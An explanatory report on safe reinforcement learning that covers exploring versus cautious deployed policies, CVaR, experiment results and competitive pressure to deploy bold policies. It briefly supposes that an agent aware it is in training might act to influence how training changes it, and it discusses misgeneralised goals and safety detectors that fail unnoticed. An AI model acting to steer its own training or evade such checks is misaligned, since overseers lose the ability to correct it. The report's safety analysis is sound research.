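# Competitive pressure to deploy a bold exploring AI policy instead of a cautious one

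## The split between exploring and deployed policies, and the argument that competition will undo it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) describes the agent's goal as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. Exploration is the part of learning in which the agent tries actions whose results it cannot yet predict.

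Some methods for safer reinforcement learning train two policies. One explores during training to gather experience, and the other, a more cautious policy, learns from that experience and is deployed. This arrangement is called "the split" below. It depends on developers' restraint, because they could usually use the same experience to train a bolder policy with better average results. They might stop deploying the cautious policy if customers preferred the bold one and rivals were ready to supply it.

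### A robot with two routes

A robot delivering parcels across an industrial estate, for example, can cut through a loading yard or go round by the road. The yard is quicker, and the robot earns more reward for arriving early. Crossing the yard normally causes 2 points of damage through wear, but if a forklift is working there, the robot takes a knock that causes 20. The robot cannot tell in advance whether the forklift is there. The road always causes 4 points of damage. The owner wants the quickest route that keeps the damage at or below 5.

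*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) used these costs in a small simulated maze, with a guard in place of the forklift. In one setting, the guard was present 10% of the time. At that rate, the average cost of the yard is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8, below the limit and slightly below the cost of the road. A robot that considers only average cost will cross the yard every time. Over a thousand deliveries, it will accumulate about 3,800 points of cost, compared with 4,000 by road, arrive sooner, and collide with the forklift about a hundred times.

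Conditional value at risk (CVaR) measures the average outcome in the worst cases. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the original version of the maze, defines it as the expected return given that the return falls at or below a chosen quantile. For costs, it is the average over the highest-cost cases, say the worst 5%. Since 10% of yard crossings end in a collision, every crossing in the worst 5% is a collision, and the CVaR is 20. A robot that must keep its CVaR within 5 therefore goes by road.

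The two measures disagree over a wide range of probabilities. Let p be the chance that the forklift is there. The average cost of crossing is 2 + 18p, which stays within the limit until p reaches one in six. The CVaR, which is the average cost over the worst 5% of cases, is 2 + 360p when p is at most 5%, and it stays within the limit only until p reaches one in 120. When p is between one in 120 and one in six, the robot crosses the yard if its owner limits the average cost but takes the road if its owner limits the CVaR.

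### Optimism and pessimism

The forklift is a matter of chance, so it could hit the robot even if the robot's estimate of p were exact. With an alley the robot has never entered, the problem is ignorance, which learning can reduce.

The standard method scores each option by its estimated reward, adjusted for the estimate's uncertainty. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) gives the rule in its simplest form. An agent that is free to explore adds a multiple of the uncertainty to each estimate and picks the option with the highest score, while an agent that can't collect new data subtracts the multiple instead. Suppose the road has an estimated reward of 10 with an uncertainty of 1, and the alley has an estimated reward of 8 with an uncertainty of 5. With a multiple of one, the optimistic scores are 11 for the road and 13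 for the alley, so the robot tries the alley. The pessimistic scores are 9 and 3, so it keeps to the road.

Optimism works during training because it corrects itself. The bonus sends the agent to poorly explored places, and visiting them shrinks the error in its estimates. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this explanation for one widely studied algorithm of this kind. If the alley turns out to be a dead end, its score drops and the robot stops going there. If the robot has stopped learning, the score stays high and the robot keeps driving into the dead end every day.

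A cautious policy may guard against chance, ignorance, or both, giving up some average reward to do so. A bold policy is one a developer could deploy and would choose for its average performance, with no penalty for risk or uncertainty.

### Why explore with one policy and deploy another

A cautious learner on its own may never find the good cautious policy. Greenberg and colleagues call one version of this problem blindness to success. A common way to train for CVaR is to run a batch of attempts and learn only from the worst 5%. In their maze, those attempts nearly always met the guard on the short path or never reached the goal. The safe long path does not appear among them, so the algorithm cannot learn it. Pessimism about the unknown has a similar limit. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), pessimistic algorithms can compete with the best policy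 that the data cover. If the data include no trips down the alley, a pessimistic robot will not discover that the alley was the best route.

Somebody therefore has to collect broad data, which is dangerous. Much of reinforcement learning theory ignores this danger by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, and so can recover from every mistake. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) dropped that assumption. They considered agents that are guaranteed to eventually act optimally, given the situation they are then in, in any environment a computer could simulate. They proved that such an agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1, provided that the real environment offers no way to get near-maximal reward forever. (An incapacitated agent can no longer even bring about its own destruction.)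 The agent can never rule out that one more attempt at some course of action would bring maximal reward from then on. It therefore has to keep trying everything, and eventually something it tries destroys or incapacitates it.

That theorem's guarantee is far stronger than a delivery robot needs, and a practical explorer can stop long before it has tried everything. Still, the result makes it hard to expect thorough exploration to be harmless in general.

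The split puts exploration where mistakes do little harm, such as a simulator or a fenced-off yard, and keeps the explorer there. Mark, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe a clear version in *Offline Retraining for Online RL*. They give the explorer the task reward plus a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. It acts in the environment for a fixed number of steps, and the system stores everything that happens. They then train a new policy from scratch on the whole record, using a pessimistic method and the task reward alone. Only that policy is meant for deployment. The extra training takes computing time but no further contact with the environment.

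McCarthy and colleagues also use a separate exploration policy only to choose actions during training, and it helped their cautious learner find the long path more often. They say that their method aims for safe policies at deployment and does not guarantee safe exploration. That is not enough when the agent has to learn in the real world. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) let the agent explore, but they add a pessimistic forecast of future harm to a running total of the harm so far. When the sum reaches the safety budget, a conservative policy takes over. In their setting, the agent may perform badly while it learns, but it has to stay safe throughout.

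### The explorer, the bold policy and the loosened cautious policy

Commercial pressure mostly does not favor releasing the exploring policy, because exploring policies tend to be bad at the task. Mark and colleagues show this with a toy problem in which an agent has to reach an apple on the far side of a wall. The demonstrations in its data go over the wall, but the route underneath is shorter. An exploration bonus large enough to pull the agent off the demonstrated path also kept it wandering, and the best policy under the combined reward did not even head for the apple. The policy they trained afterwards on the same data took the shorter route. Customers would not pay for a delivery robot that used the exploring policy, because it would spend its time inspecting alleys instead of making deliveries.

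A developer might be tempted to deploy a bold policy that exploits what the explorer learned. In the example, this is the robot that crosses the yard on every trip, not because it has anything left to learn, but because crossing is worth the collisions on average. Separating exploration from deployment does not prevent this, since the deployed policy can still be bold. *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) presents an algorithm that learns an exploration policy and a task policy from the same record and uses the task policy at test time. The task policy simply maximises the ordinary reward, so in this report's terms the algorithm pairs an explorer with a bold policy.

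The split can also erode without anyone swapping one policy for another. Suppose the developer ships the robot that takes the road, and customers complain that it is slow. An update then raises the cost limit from 5 to 20, or widens the "worst 5%" to the worst 60%. Either change is enough to send the robot through the yard. The second is enough because the worst 60% of crossings cost exactly 5 on average when the forklift is there one time in ten. The product still has a risk limit, and the developer can still describe it as risk-averse, but it now behaves like the bold policy.

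### The argument

The case for expecting the split to break down has five premises.

1. The bold policy performs better than the cautious one on the measure that buyers see.
2. The developer can deploy the bold policy, and some deployed work may even require exploring.
3. The developer gains more from deploying it than it expects to lose.
4. Rivals punish restraint.
5. No law, liability or agreement outweighs these incentives.

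Therefore the split will not last.

The whole argument depends on premise 1. The performance gap is the bold policy's average performance minus the cautious policy's, on whatever measure buyers or developers use. If it is zero, deploying the bold policy gives no competitive advantage. (The gap is one form of what AI safety researchers call an alignment tax, the extra cost, delay or lost performance of a safer system.) The gap may not always be positive. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) presents an idealised pessimistic agent that at least matches the performance of the mentor it learns from, although the construction is practical only for very simple classes of model. On two of their tasks, Mark and colleagues got a working policy only with pessimistic training. When they used a standard method on the same data instead, the agent's estimates of future reward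 exploded and the resulting policy was useless.

The words "that buyers see" matter too, because rare harms seldom show up in a short trial. If the forklift is in the yard on one trip in a hundred, the worst 5% of crossings still have an average cost of 5.6, so the cautious robot still takes the road. A customer who tests the bold robot on fifty deliveries has about a 60% chance of seeing no collision. A customer who sees none will measure quicker deliveries and a cost of 2 per trip, against 4 for the cautious robot, and will therefore overestimate the bold robot's advantage.

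The technical half of premise 2 is easy to accept, because the two policies often have the same form and are in the same program. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Decoupling Exploration and Utilization*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) copy the parameters of their optimistic policy into their pessimistic one at regular intervals during training. It is less clear whether deployed work requires exploring. A robot that pauses at the gate to look for the forklift is also gathering information, but it does so as part of the delivery.

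Premises 3 and 4 are separate claims, and the argument can survive without the one about rivals. A firm with no competitors would still switch if the bold policy brought in more than it expected to lose through accidents. Rivals increase what a firm loses by holding back. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) models firms that value first place above second and second above third, and finds that each has an incentive to cut its investment in responsible development to protect its expected rank. The model assumes that such investment does less for speed than other uses of the money, which is roughly premise 1. The laboratory game reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some behavioural support. Participants responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind showed a stronger tendency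 to choose the unsafe option.

Premise 5 is the most sweeping and the easiest to attack. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats racing between developers as a serious danger but holds that competition does not always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, respondents left comments on both sides. One expected developers to avoid an AI version of Three Mile Island, the 1979 nuclear accident in the United States, for fear of a backlash from the public and regulators. Another attributed quite severe harms to corner-cutting and pressure to deploy.

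The evidence on the argument as a whole is mostly indirect. A limited search of research papers found no study of a developer choosing between deploying the exploring policy and deploying the cautious one. The closest work is *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), a philosophical analysis of how much risk AI agents should take on their users' behalf. It examines the philosopher Lara Buchak's principle that someone deciding for a person whose attitude to risk is unknown should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. For example, a carpool driver who finds the back seatbelts broken may fix them without asking anyone, even if this makes everyone late, but needs everyone's permission to drive with them broken. The objection is that this principle counts the harm of exposing people to losses but ignores the harm of denying them gains, as an overly timid financial adviser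 does to a client. *Risk Alignment* does not settle which default is right, and it acknowledges that users may want an AI that takes more risks than its developers are willing to allow.

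## When the bold policy performs better, and by how much

The case for the split breaking down starts from a performance gap, so the size of that gap and its causes both matter. With B for the bold policy's average performance and C for the cautious policy's, the gap is

G = B − C.

Two imaginary policies help to explain where it comes from. Suppose someone knew the environment exactly and picked the best policy that respects the risk limit. Call its average performance S. Now suppose the developer has limited data and also penalises actions whose results are uncertain. Call the average performance of the best policy under that penalty U. The gap then splits into three parts:

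G = (B − S) + (S − U) + (U − C).

B − S is the performance that a policy gives up to stay within the safety limit. S − U is the performance lost by penalising uncertainty, as when a robot avoids a usable alley because it has too few records of it. U − C is the performance lost when training is too timid to find a better policy that the same rules allow. A developer can reduce the second loss by collecting data and the third by improving the training, but the first stays unless somebody changes the limit or the task. In practice, any of these differences can be negative. For example, a bold policy tuned to an inaccurate simulator may do worse in the real yard than a careful one.

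The guarded maze shows how much the parts of the gap can differ. In the version that McCarthy and colleagues used, the agent loses one point for each of its first 32 steps and gains 16 for reaching the goal. Suppose the short route takes 12 steps and the long route 24 (these step counts are invented). The agent scores 4 on the short route, −8 on the long route, and −32 if it never reaches the goal. A cautious policy that takes the long route scores 12 points less than a bold policy that takes the short one, entirely because of the constraint. If the cautious policy never reaches the goal, the gap is 36 points, 24 of which come from timid learning.

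The explorer is not in the formula because its search for information usually makes it perform the task too poorly to deploy. Wendl and colleagues found that too much optimism led to over-exploration and worse short-term results, though the shortfall shrank as training continued.

### How ORAC explores

Optimistic Risk-averse Actor Critic (ORAC), which McCarthy and colleagues proposed, illustrates the difference between an explorer and a bold policy. In an actor-critic method, one neural network (the actor) chooses actions, and others (the critics) estimate what each action will lead to. ORAC's target policy is the cautious policy meant for deployment. In each situation, this policy draws an action, such as a speed or a steering angle, from a bell curve. During training, ORAC shifts the centre of that curve as follows.

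1. Two critics estimate the action's future reward. ORAC takes their mean and adds a multiple of their disagreement. If they estimate 10 and 12, the mean is 11 and the standard deviation is 1, so a multiple of 4 gives an upper bound of 15.
2. Other critics estimate the whole distribution of future cost. At each point of the distribution, ORAC takes the critics' mean and subtracts a multiple of their disagreement. It then averages the high-cost end, which gives a lower bound on the CVaR of cost.
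3. ORAC decides how heavily to count that cost. The weight is λ − (c − q), or zero if that is negative, where λ is a weight learned during training, c is the cost limit and q is the lower bound from step 2. When q is below the limit, the weight falls and the explorer leans towards reward. When q is above it, the weight rises.
4. ORAC moves the centre of the bell curve in the direction that most increases the upper bound on reward minus the weighted lower bound on cost. A parameter, δ, limits how far the new curve may depart from the target policy's curve. The width stays the same.
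5. The agent acts on a draw from the shifted curve and stores the result. The target policy then trains on the stored experience with its usual risk-averse objective.

The explorer is therefore optimistic about uncertainty in the critics' estimates, because it subtracts their disagreement from the cost. It is still careful about bad luck, because it counts only the high-cost outcomes.

McCarthy and colleagues start δ at 4 and lower it linearly to 0 over training. At 0 the shift disappears and the explorer and the target policy are the same, so a developer who finishes training with ORAC has no separate explorer to ship. The bold alternative in their experiments is Soft Actor-Critic Lagrangian, a risk-neutral algorithm that is trained to keep only the average cost within the limit. They also tested Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), the older cautious method that ORAC extends.

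### The guarded maze

McCarthy and colleagues ran the maze at two settings. With the guard present 10% of the time, the short route has the average cost of 3.8 worked out earlier. At 15%, the average is

0.85 × 2 + 0.15 × 20 = 4.7.

That is more than the long route's 4 but still within a limit of 5 on the average. At both settings, the short route exceeds the same limit on the worst 5% of trips, which all cost 20.

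McCarthy and colleagues trained each algorithm ten times per setting. The risk-neutral agent took the short route every time. WCSAC found the long route in six of ten runs with the guard at 15% and in three with the guard at 10%. ORAC found it in all ten runs at 15% and in eight at 10%. These rates are rough because each comes from only ten runs. The WCSAC agents that missed the long route got stuck and took neither route. The researchers think these agents overestimated the cost of the long route and so explored too little to correct the estimate.

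The performance gap between the bold robot and a cautious one that got stuck in training would be very large. Most of it would come from the training failure, though someone comparing the two might blame the safety limit. Better exploration fixes that failure without causing any more collisions.

### The gap in three larger simulations

McCarthy and colleagues also measured reward and cost in three more complex tasks. In PointGoal1, a simulated robot drives to a target around fixed obstacles. In PointButton1, it has to press the correct button while avoiding moving obstacles as well. Each collision, entry into a hazard zone or wrong button adds 1 to the cost, and the limit is 10 per episode. CityLearn simulates a building over one month with random power cuts. The controller earns reward by drawing less power from the grid and incurs cost when the indoor temperature differs from its target,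 with a limit of 720, or one degree per time step. The cautious policies had to stay within the limit over the worst 25% of episodes in the two robot tasks and the worst 5% in CityLearn.

| Task | Policy | Average reward | Average cost | Average cost in the worst cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 (limit 10, worst 25%) | Risk-neutral | 35.1 | 15.5 | 31.0 |
| | WCSAC | 32.1 | 3.9 | 10.6 |
| | ORAC | 32.8 | 3.9 | 10.0 |
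| PointButton1 (limit 10, worst 25%) | Risk-neutral | 14.6 | 19.7 | 36.1 |
| | WCSAC | 10.1 | 4.7 | 11.4 |
| | ORAC | 11.2 | 4.7 | 12.7 |
| CityLearn (limit 720, worst 5%) | Risk-neutral | −605.9 | 772.6 | 861.2 |
| | WCSAC | −1417.6 | 623.3 | 699.7 |
| | ORAC | −1299.3 | 629.6 | 702.8 |

The bold policy earned the most reward in all three tasks. It beat ORAC by 2.3 points in PointGoal1 (about 7%), 3.4 in PointButton1 (about 23%) and 693 in CityLearn. In CityLearn, ORAC's penalty for drawing on the grid was more than twice the bold policy's. ORAC closed about a quarter of the gap between WCSAC and the bold policy in the robot tasks, and about a seventh of it in CityLearn. The robot results are noisy. In PointGoal1, ORAC beat WCSAC by 0.7 points, but the standard deviation across ORAC's runs was 2.4.

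These figures don't isolate how much reward is lost by limiting the worst cases, because the bold policy failed in every task to meet its own, weaker requirement of keeping the average cost within the limit. A bold policy that met this requirement would probably have earned less reward. On the other hand, ORAC and WCSAC both slightly exceeded their worst-case limit in PointButton1, and staying within it might have reduced their reward too.

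Moving from the bold policy to a mildly cautious one gave up less reward, and removed far more cost, than moving from there to a stricter one. McCarthy and colleagues also trained ORAC to respect the limit over the worst half of episodes instead of the worst quarter. In PointButton1, that milder version earned a reward of 13.9, which was 0.7 less than the bold policy, and cut the average cost from 19.7 to 5.4. Moving on to the worst quarter gave up another 2.7 points of reward and lowered the average cost by 0.7. In PointGoal1, the milder version gave up 0.9 points of reward and lowered the cost by 10.6, and the stricter one gave up a further 1.4 points to lower it by another 1.0. A developer under pressure would be most tempted to drop the strictest part of the limit.

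Which policy performs better also depends on whether the buyer's measure includes harm. Suppose a buyer subtracts w points of reward for each unit of cost. In PointGoal1, ORAC earns 2.3 fewer points of reward and incurs 11.6 fewer units of cost, so the buyer should prefer it if w is above 2.3 / 11.6, or about 0.2. The break-even value is also about 0.2 in PointButton1, and it is 4.8 in CityLearn. A buyer who sees only delivery times has a w of zero and always prefers the bold policy.

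Simulated reward is a poor guide to how much money is at stake. Even percentage differences in reward are unreliable, because adding a constant to every reward changes them without changing the behaviour. Hazards are also unusually common in the simulations. Testers would notice the faults of a policy that averages 15 units of cost per episode almost at once, whereas the harms that worry regulators may occur once in many thousands of trips. McCarthy and colleagues tested each robot policy on 1,000 episodes, 100 from each of ten training runs. A test of that size has about a 90% chance of missing an accident that happens once in 10,000 episodes.

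### Timidity that buys no safety

Some of the remaining gap may come from poor training. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026), simulated cars learned to overtake on a two-lane highway under a cost limit close to zero. One version explored in ORAC's style and another used a new exploration rule. When a direction expected to increase reward would also raise the cost, the new rule removes the conflicting part, so each exploratory step should improve both reward and cost.

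The two versions were about equally safe in 2,000 test drives, with 97 collisions for the ORAC-style car and 99 for the other. But the ORAC-style car ran out of time in 887 of its drives (44%), and the other car never did. The extra hesitation made the car almost no safer in this case, though a customer might conclude that a safe car has to leave that many trips unfinished.

Li and colleagues trained each driving policy only once, so an unlucky run could account for part of the difference. The difference was smaller in their other scenarios, with 86 timeouts against 5 at a T-junction and 12 against none at a crossroads. The simulator also distorts the collision counts, because surrounding cars change lanes instantly and without signalling, which makes some crashes very hard to avoid.

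### When the simulator is wrong

A bold policy can meet a safety limit under training conditions and exceed it when conditions change. Han and Feng (2026) tested this in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, using PointGoal2, a harder version of the navigation task. Under training conditions, a policy trained only in the standard simulator earned a reward of 93.0 with a safety cost of 9.7, just within the limit of 10. The paper's cautious method earned 35.2 with a safety cost of 9.5. In simulated environments with altered conditions, the standard policy earned 91.4, but its safety cost rose to 29.6, while the cautious method earned 49.6 with a safety cost of 8.9. A demonstration under training conditions would have shown a large gap in reward and almost no difference in safety.

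Their method treats caution as a temporary charge for ignorance. It was trained without extra risk aversion and becomes more careful at deployment. Han and Feng prove that a policy with no extra caution has an expected cost of at most

d + L × ε(N),

where d is the limit, ε(N) is the error in the agent's estimate of its environment after N observations, and L measures how strongly cost responds to that error. The cautious policy has to save at least L × ε(N) to make up for it. As observations accumulate, the error shrinks and the agent can relax. In their experiments it relaxed a good deal, but never all the way to risk neutrality.

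*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) offers another way to lose less performance to uncertainty. It uses data from a policy already known to be safe to calibrate how far a new, untested policy may depart from the safe one. The user states a tolerance for risk, and the method guarantees that the new policy will stay within it. In tasks that included question answering and designing biological molecules, performance could improve under this control. A developer who can measure how much boldness is acceptable has less need to penalize everything unfamiliar.

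An inaccurate simulator can even put the cautious policy ahead. Han and Feng also trained a simulated car to follow a human driver. The standard policy led by 477.7 to 434.1 under training conditions, but the cautious one led by 364.9 to 284.4 when conditions changed, though results varied widely (standard deviations of 161 and 276). The standard policy was also a weak baseline. Another risk-neutral policy, trained on randomly varied simulators, earned 405.3, with a cost of 21.6 against a limit of 20. A competent rival could therefore have regained most of the bold policy's advantage while only slightly exceeding the limit.

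Patel and Ruszczyński (2026), in *Mini-Batch Risk-Averse Deep Q-Learning*, explain why mild caution can raise the average. Their method draws a few possible outcomes of an action, often just two, and gives extra weight to the worst. In the example of the delivery robot, suppose the simulator puts a forklift in the yard 10% of the time, so that a robot that considers only average cost crosses (3.8 against 4). A robot that imagines two crossings and counts only the worse one meets a forklift with probability

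1 − 0.9² = 19%.

The cautious robot therefore expects to lose 2 + 18 × 0.19 = 5.42 points by crossing, and takes the road. If the simulator is right, it loses 0.2 points more per trip than it would by crossing. If the forklift is there 19% of the time, it loses 1.42 points less. Leaving aside the time saved by the short cut, the cautious robot loses fewer points on average whenever the true rate exceeds one in nine, so a small error in the simulator is enough to make the road the better choice.

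For a broad class of risk measures, being averse to risk is equivalent to planning for the worst average over a set of slightly different environments. Patel and Ruszczyński tested this idea on a simulated underwater robot that collects data and must transmit it before something destroys the robot. Across 300 environments it had not trained in, the cautious policy had a better average and a smaller spread of bad outcomes whenever the simulator was wrong.

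Caution can also improve learning. In *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues (2022) gave worse episodes more weight during training without discarding the good ones. In six navigation environments, moderate pessimism could both reduce accident penalties and raise total reward. The total includes those penalties, so a buyer who looks only at speed would miss part of the improvement. The amount of pessimism matters, because training on only the worst 5% of attempts kept agents in Greenberg and colleagues' maze from learning from their successes.

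### A safeguard that earns reward

A safeguard can increase reward when accidents end the task. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) trained simulated walking robots with two controllers. The main policy acts while the robot is close to its normal upright posture. When the robot leans or sinks too far, a separately trained recovery policy takes over and tries to bring it upright. They regard the recovery policy as a fallback to keep permanently after training.

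On a simulated Go1, a four-legged robot made by Unitree, switching off the fallback recovery policy cut average reward by about 11%, from 5,384 to 4,800. The recovery policy had been active in only about 5% of steps, but without it the robot fell 0.39 times per episode, and a fall ends the episode. Switching it off made no measurable difference on the other two robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, because the main policy had learned to stay upright by itself.

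Separate runs suggest that the Go1 result isn't explained by the main policy having learned to work with a fallback, which may make removing the fallback an unfair test of what a bold developer could build. Ordinary training with no recovery policy at any stage produced a controller that earned about 3,600, while SafeExplorer's controller earned about 4,800 with recovery switched off.

Daneshmand and colleagues also prove that the difference cannot exceed 2r/(1 − γ)² times the share of steps that the main policy would spend outside the safe region, where r is the largest reward per step and γ is the discount applied to later rewards. With their values, the multiplier is about 200,000, so the bound is far too loose to predict the difference. But it does imply that the fallback loses no reward once the main policy would stay in the safe region on its own.

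Even with the fallback, a bolder policy can still earn more reward. When the Go1 was allowed to lean as far as the loosest setting permitted throughout training, it earned 5,817 instead of 5,509 and fell 1,466 times during training instead of 830. On a fourth robot, Walker2D, the best setting cut training falls to about a quarter but lowered the reward by 25%. Training with a recovery policy that was too weak led to roughly three times as many falls as training without one. These results all come from simulation, and the method requires a good recovery policy before the main training begins.

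### Caution only where the danger is

SafeExplorer is cautious only when the robot is about to fall. The same approach could make very expensive precautions affordable for AI systems in general. Suppose a developer can make an action much safer by having several slower, more thoroughly vetted models check it, at 100 times the ordinary cost. Doing this for every action would multiply the cost of the product by 100, and a cheaper rival would have an obvious opening. If the developer does it only for a share f of actions, and the safe treatment costs k times as much as the ordinary one, the total cost relative to the ordinary product is

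1 + f × (k − 1).

When k is 100 and f is 0.1% of actions, the total is 1.099, an increase of about 10%. When f is 1%, the total is 1.99, almost double. The alignment tax in lost performance can be calculated similarly. A cautious policy that earns 23% less than the bold one, as ORAC did in PointButton1, lowers the average by only 2.3% if it handles only the tasks that could do serious harm, those make up one task in ten, and all tasks are worth the same.

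The developer first has to recognise the dangerous tasks, which is difficult. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and a detector catches 95% of those but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It then flags about 1.1% of all actions, about nine in ten of them harmless, and the extra cost rises from 10% to about 108%. The extra cost stays below 20% only if the detector flags no more than about one harmless action in 1,000. Even then, the 5% of dangerous actions it misses get no special treatment.

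Walker2D shows how a detector can fail without anyone noticing. In the original version, Daneshmand and colleagues triggered recovery with a combined measure of the robot's height and tilt. Once the safe region had grown, a robot that sank to the ground never scored high enough to trigger recovery. In those runs, 61% of the falls happened in episodes where the recovery policy never acted, even though it saved the robot at least 96% of the time in separate tests. They had to rescale the measure before it caught both kinds of fall. The delivery robot has a harder problem because it cannot see the forklift before it enters the yard, so it would have to treat every crossing as dangerous.

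A developer can avoid some of this guesswork by routing dangerous actions through one place. Companies already do this with money by giving a few trusted employees access to the bank account and having everyone else send a request. A developer could likewise let only a specially vetted agent make payments or alter a company's main database, and use the faster agent for everything else. A detector then doesn't have to judge each action, because the faster agent has no permission to take the dangerous ones. This works less well against harm that builds up across many ordinary actions that need no special permission.

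## Whether a deployed agent can do without exploring

A developer who keeps the split expects the cautious policy to do its job with what it learned in training. A delivery robot that works on the same estate for years might manage this. It is harder for a robot that starts on a new estate every Monday, because it can't learn in training which alleys there are dead ends. If such a robot has to try things out to be useful, the split cannot keep all exploration away from customers, and a policy that never explores will do the job worse than one that does.

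### Exploring between attempts and during them

Reinforcement learning usually divides experience into episodes. An episode is one attempt at a task, such as a delivery or a game, after which the environment resets.

Across-episode exploration is variation that the training algorithm introduces between attempts to find better policies. The simplest method, ε-greedy, replaces the agent's chosen action with a random one a small fraction ε of the time. If ε is 1% and a delivery takes 500 steps, the robot makes about five random moves per delivery. The policy does not select these moves based on what it might learn from them. A programmer chose the rule and can set ε to zero when the robot ships.

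In within-episode exploration, the policy itself gathers information while doing the task. OpenAI Five, OpenAI's system for playing the video game Dota 2, learned to do this. OpenAI varied the health of Roshan, a powerful monster, between training games, and the agents learned to check it during each game. An agent that trains in many slightly different environments learns to investigate the one it is in because doing so earns more reward before the episode ends.

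The split removes only across-episode exploration from the product. Both the cautious and the bold policy still explore within episodes, which makes them harder to check. With ε-greedy exploration, an engineer can test the policy with ε set to zero, then separately work out how much harm a few random moves could do where the agent operates. With learned exploration, the same network controls when the agent investigates and when it does its task, so the engineer has no non-exploring version to test or fall back on.

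That contrast can be exaggerated. Exploration is usually called safe if the agent avoids damaging mistakes while it learns, and ε-greedy exploration is not safe in this sense because random moves can drop a robot into a trap. If exploration comes from an added bonus, programmers can also leave the bonus out when they train the policy for release, as Mark and colleagues did. The difficulty applies to the information-gathering that remains.

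An agent also explores to pursue whatever goal it has learned, which may not be the goal its developer intended. For example, an agent might train in small mazes where a green arrow always marks the exit, then work in larger mazes where the arrow and the exit are in different places. If it has learned to look for the arrow, exploring will make it better at finding arrows but won't correct its goal, because it has no reason to visit both places to find out which one the developer meant.

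An agent that is unsure what its users want has a reason to find out, and researchers have trained simple agents that work out a person's aim by interacting with them. But it is hard to give an advanced agent the right kind of uncertainty and to verify that it has it. Commercial pressure may not help much either, because customers will soon notice that an agent can't find its way around but may take far longer to notice that it is efficiently pursuing the wrong goal.

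How far ahead a policy explores depends on the period over which training counts its reward. In ordinary episodic training, nothing that happens after the episode counts, so the policy gains nothing by using today's delivery to gather information for tomorrow's. (An agent that understood it was in training might be an exception, because it could have a reason to influence how training changes it.) But work may not always be divided into episodes. People learn all their lives without anyone resetting their surroundings, and agents may come to work in the same way. If an assignment lasts a month, working slowly on the first day to learn how to do the rest faster is both exploration and ordinary work. The developer could still remove any random variation that engineers had added from outside, but would have to retrain the policy to remove exploration that training had rewarded.

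### What one try is worth

A small example shows how the length of the job changes the value of exploring. An agent will work for T rounds. A known option pays 1 point per round. An untried option either always pays 3 points, with probability 0.3, or always pays nothing, and one try is enough to tell which. An agent that sticks with the known option earns T points. An agent that tries the other one expects 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 points in the first round. From then on it uses whichever option is better, and expects 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6 points per round. Trying the option once therefore changes the expected total by

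0.9 + 1.6 × (T − 1) − T = −0.1 + 0.6 × (T − 1).

If the job lasts one round, the agent loses 0.1 points on average by choosing the untried option. If it lasts two rounds, the agent gains 0.5, and if it lasts 100, it gains 59.3. The option's odds are the same in each case, but a longer job gives the agent more rounds to use what it learns.

If the first try also carries a 1% chance of a one-off loss of L points, the expected gain from trying falls by 0.01 × L. Over 100 rounds, not trying is better only if L exceeds 5,930 points, which is about 59 times what the known option yields over the whole job. The threshold is 530 over ten rounds and 59,930 over 1,000. So the longer an agent works by itself in one setting, the more a policy that tries things outperforms one that doesn't, and the worse an accident has to be to justify not trying.

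The risk of losing the agent is seldom enough to make caution the better choice. Even if the 1% accident wrecked the robot and it earned nothing, trying would still be worth 0.99 × 159.3, or about 158 points, against 100 for caution. The chance of a wreck would have to exceed about 37% for caution to be better. Caution does become the better choice when the harm is larger than anything the agent could earn, such as a serious injury or the loss of somebody else's only copy of their records. But an owner who does not have to pay for that harm will consider only the possible loss of the robot, and will let it try.

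The risk also adds up as an agent tries more new options. If each has an independent 1% chance of an accident, an agent that tries 100 of them has about a 63% chance of causing at least one accident.

Whether a deployed agent has to explore depends largely on whether an untried option works equally well for every customer. If it does, the developer can try it once in a test yard and ship the result to a thousand robots. The split still works, and customers lose nothing. If the result differs from site to site, someone has to find it out at each site. Premise 2 is therefore weak for a machine that does one standard task in standard surroundings, and much stronger for an agent that has to learn the habits of a particular office or the quirks of one company's software.

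Even on site, the agent may be able to find out without taking the risk. Suppose the owner of the delivery robot puts a camera at the gate of the loading yard, and checking the picture costs the robot 0.5 points in lost time. When the forklift is absent, which is 90% of the time, the robot crosses at a cost of 2.5. When the forklift is there, the robot takes the road at a cost of 4.5. The average is

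0.9 × 2.5 + 0.1 × 4.5 = 2.7,

compared with 3.8 for crossing blind and 4 for always taking the road. The worst 5% of trips now cost 4.5, which is within the owner's limit of 5. By gathering information, the cautious robot gets to use the short cut on nine trips out of ten, and it beats a bold robot that doesn't look. A developer who wants to keep the cautious policy competitive should therefore train it to look before it acts, and not just to stay away.

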